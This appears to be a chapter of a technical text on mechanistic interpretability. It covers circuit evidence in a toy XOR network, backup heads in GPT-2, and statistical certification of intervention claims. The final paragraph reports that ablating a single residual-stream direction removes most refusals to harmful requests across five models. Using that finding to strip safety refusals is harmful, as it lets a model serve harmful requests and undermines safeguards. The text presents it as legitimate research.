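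One can account for an omitted weight by multiplying it by the largest activation its sender can reach. For h₃, this gives 10 × 0 = 0 if both inputs stay between 0 and 1, and 10 × 0.5 = 5 if the input (2, 1) is possible. Leaving h₃ out is harmless in the first case but a serious error in the second.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verification program to check a circuit over a continuous range of inputs. The method gives the full network and a copy of the circuit the same input, and holds everything outside the circuit constant in the copy. The program then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. A circuit of h₁ and h₂ agrees exactly with the full network as long as a + b is at most 2.5. If each input could reach 1.3, the sum could reach 2.6, and the outputs could differ by 10 × 0.1 = 1. In experiments on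 image classifiers, the paper found that very small changes to the input could make circuits chosen by sampling disagree with the model.

They also show why removing components one at a time can mislead. In one of their examples, a circuit computes the XOR of three components with the values x₂, x₁ and x₁. Removing any one of them makes the answer wrong, so all three seem necessary. But the two copies of x₁ cancel, so removing both still gives the right answer, x₂.

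### When the weights and the interventions disagree

Both kinds of evidence can support a claim or count against it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Weights | Interventions | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the claim | Agree | The claim is right on the tested inputs, or a rival reading fits equally well | New inputs on which the remaining readings differ |
| Agree | Disagree | The sender is inactive, a backup takes over, another component cancels the effect, or the output measure is saturated | Inputs that activate the sender, joint ablation, a score in logits |
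| Disagree | Agree | The intervention opened an unused pathway, the removal created the behaviour, or the signal takes an indirect route | The omitted edges, the normal range of activations, a different kind of ablation |
| Disagree | Disagree | The claim is wrong, or it uses the wrong features | A new claim based on the largest contributions on an input that shows the behaviour |

Even when an explanation agrees with both the weights and the interventions, other explanations may fit too. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues examined, 85 circuits gave all the right answers, and each had an average of about 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates. When they widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but choosing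 the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

The result for h₂ on the first three inputs belongs in the second row of the table because the weight is there but the ablation has no effect. In this network, the remedy is to test (1, 1), but in a language model the cause may be a backup component that takes over after the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on the eight known backup heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. When heads are ranked by the damage from ablating each one alone, a backup head has only a 60% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen head of another kind, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Ranking the heads by how much more they matter once the three name movers are ablated raises this to 94%.

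A small effect can also come from heads that already oppose the name movers in the unmodified model, like those McDougall and colleagues studied. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes apparent self-repair on this task to such heads. Before ablating anything, one can check whether a head already lowers the right name's score, as an opposing head does, or contributes little or raises it, as a backup does.

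If interventions support a claim but the weights do not, an easy first check is to repeat the experiment with another kind of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) normally gives the edges outside a circuit their values from a corrupted prompt. When those values were replaced with averages, circuits for a code-documentation task scored 0.00 in two language models, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. A score of zero does not prove that a circuit is false, because an average can also be an unnatural value. But it means that the original score supports a claim about one kind of replacement, not about the circuit working on its own.

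### How many experiments a claim needs

We can test the XOR network on all four inputs, but a language model has far too many possible prompts, so we usually have to estimate an intervention's effect from a sample. If (1, 1) made up 1% of the inputs, a random sample of 100 would miss it 37% of the time, and in those cases h₂ would appear to do nothing.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions, and calculates how precisely the sample determines it. Suppose the score always lies between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes the number of runs, n, in advance. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate is then within ε of the true average if

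n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, an error of at most 0.05 requires 738 runs, and an error of at most 0.01 requires 18,445.

This formula isn't valid if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they like what they see. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check. The simplest version is wider, with an error of 0.07 after 2,000 runs, compared with 0.03 from the formula above. A second version, which works like a series of bets against each possible value of the average, becomes much narrower if the scores vary little.

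Asiaee applied both to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. To score a circuit, one patches its clean activations into a corrupted run and measures what share of the correct name's lead returns. The table shows how many runs it took to establish that the average score was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| Circuit | Estimated average | At least 0.90, simple interval | At least 0.90, betting interval | At least 0.95, betting interval |
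|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | More than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The savings are large, but the 3-head and 13-head circuits both pass. The certificate therefore cannot settle which heads belong in a complete circuit.

The choice of score can also hide an error. Asiaee clips recovery scores to the range 0 to 1. In the XOR network, let (0, 1) be the clean input, which outputs 1, and (1, 1) the corrupted input, which outputs 0. Patching the clean value of h₂ into the corrupted run gives an output of 2, which overshoots the clean output but counts as full recovery. Patching h₁ gives −1, which counts as no recovery. On this pair, the score would attribute the whole behaviour to h₂, and more runs would make that result more precise without correcting it. Asiaee considers such clipping often acceptable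 because extreme values can come from unnatural activations.

The result also depends on how severe the interventions are. In a classifier of handwritten digits, Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer and swapped some of their values with those from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%.

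A circuit can have a correct certificate of high agreement without computing the claimed function. If (1, 1) made up 1% of inputs, the XOR network without h₂ would agree with the full network 99% of the time. One could then correctly certify at least 95% agreement, even though the network without h₂ does not compute XOR. Asiaee states that the method makes estimates reliable but does not determine whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

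### What finite experiments can certify

He and colleagues ask which claims about a mechanism can be established with enough experiments. Their answer depends on the information distance, D\*, which measures how much evidence an experiment provides, on average, against the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false. If D\* is zero, more experiments of the same kind cannot help. For example, the XOR network gives the same outputs with and without h₃ on all inputs of 0 and 1, so those outputs alone can never establish that h₃ exists, but reading the weights or running the network on (2, 1) can.

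If D\* is greater than zero, a method that is certain to establish the claim eventually needs at least ln(1/α) / D\* experiments on average, where α is the permitted chance of asserting a false claim. Suppose the claim is that patching a certain set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, and α is 5%. If the true rate is 95%, the minimum is about 180 experiments. If the true rate is 91%, the gap above 90% is a fifth as large and the minimum is about 5,200 experiments, roughly 29 times as many.

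He and colleagues tested this on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks: identifying indirect objects, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. They replaced the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token with those from another prompt, and counted a success if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. Before the main test of each claim, they recorded the claim, the candidate heads and the expected number of interventions. They certified 220 of 223 claims that some set of at most k heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted with 80% confidence.

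Reading a claim directly off the estimated scores was much less reliable. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. With many candidate sets, at least one is likely to score above its true rate by luck. The method that He and colleagues propose accepted no such claim in 3,600 trials on language models.

One successful set of three heads shows that three are enough, but showing that three are necessary requires ruling out every single head and every pair. For each model, this took about 1,000 interventions to test single heads and 100,000 to 300,000 to test pairs. He and colleagues could certify the exact number of heads needed in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Three models from the same family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed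 two heads, while the smaller and larger models each needed three. These are counts of the heads whose outputs one must swap to change the answer. The counts don't establish what the heads compute or which weights connect them to the rest of the model.

He and colleagues also certified that removing a single direction from the residual stream stops refusals on more than 90% of harmful requests. The certification took 120 to 200 live queries in each of five models. Before the removal, the models refused 65% to 91% of a set of 572 harmful requests, and afterwards they refused at most 1.4%. A response counted as a refusal only if its first 12 tokens contained one of a list of phrases, so a model that declined using different phrases would have counted as complying.
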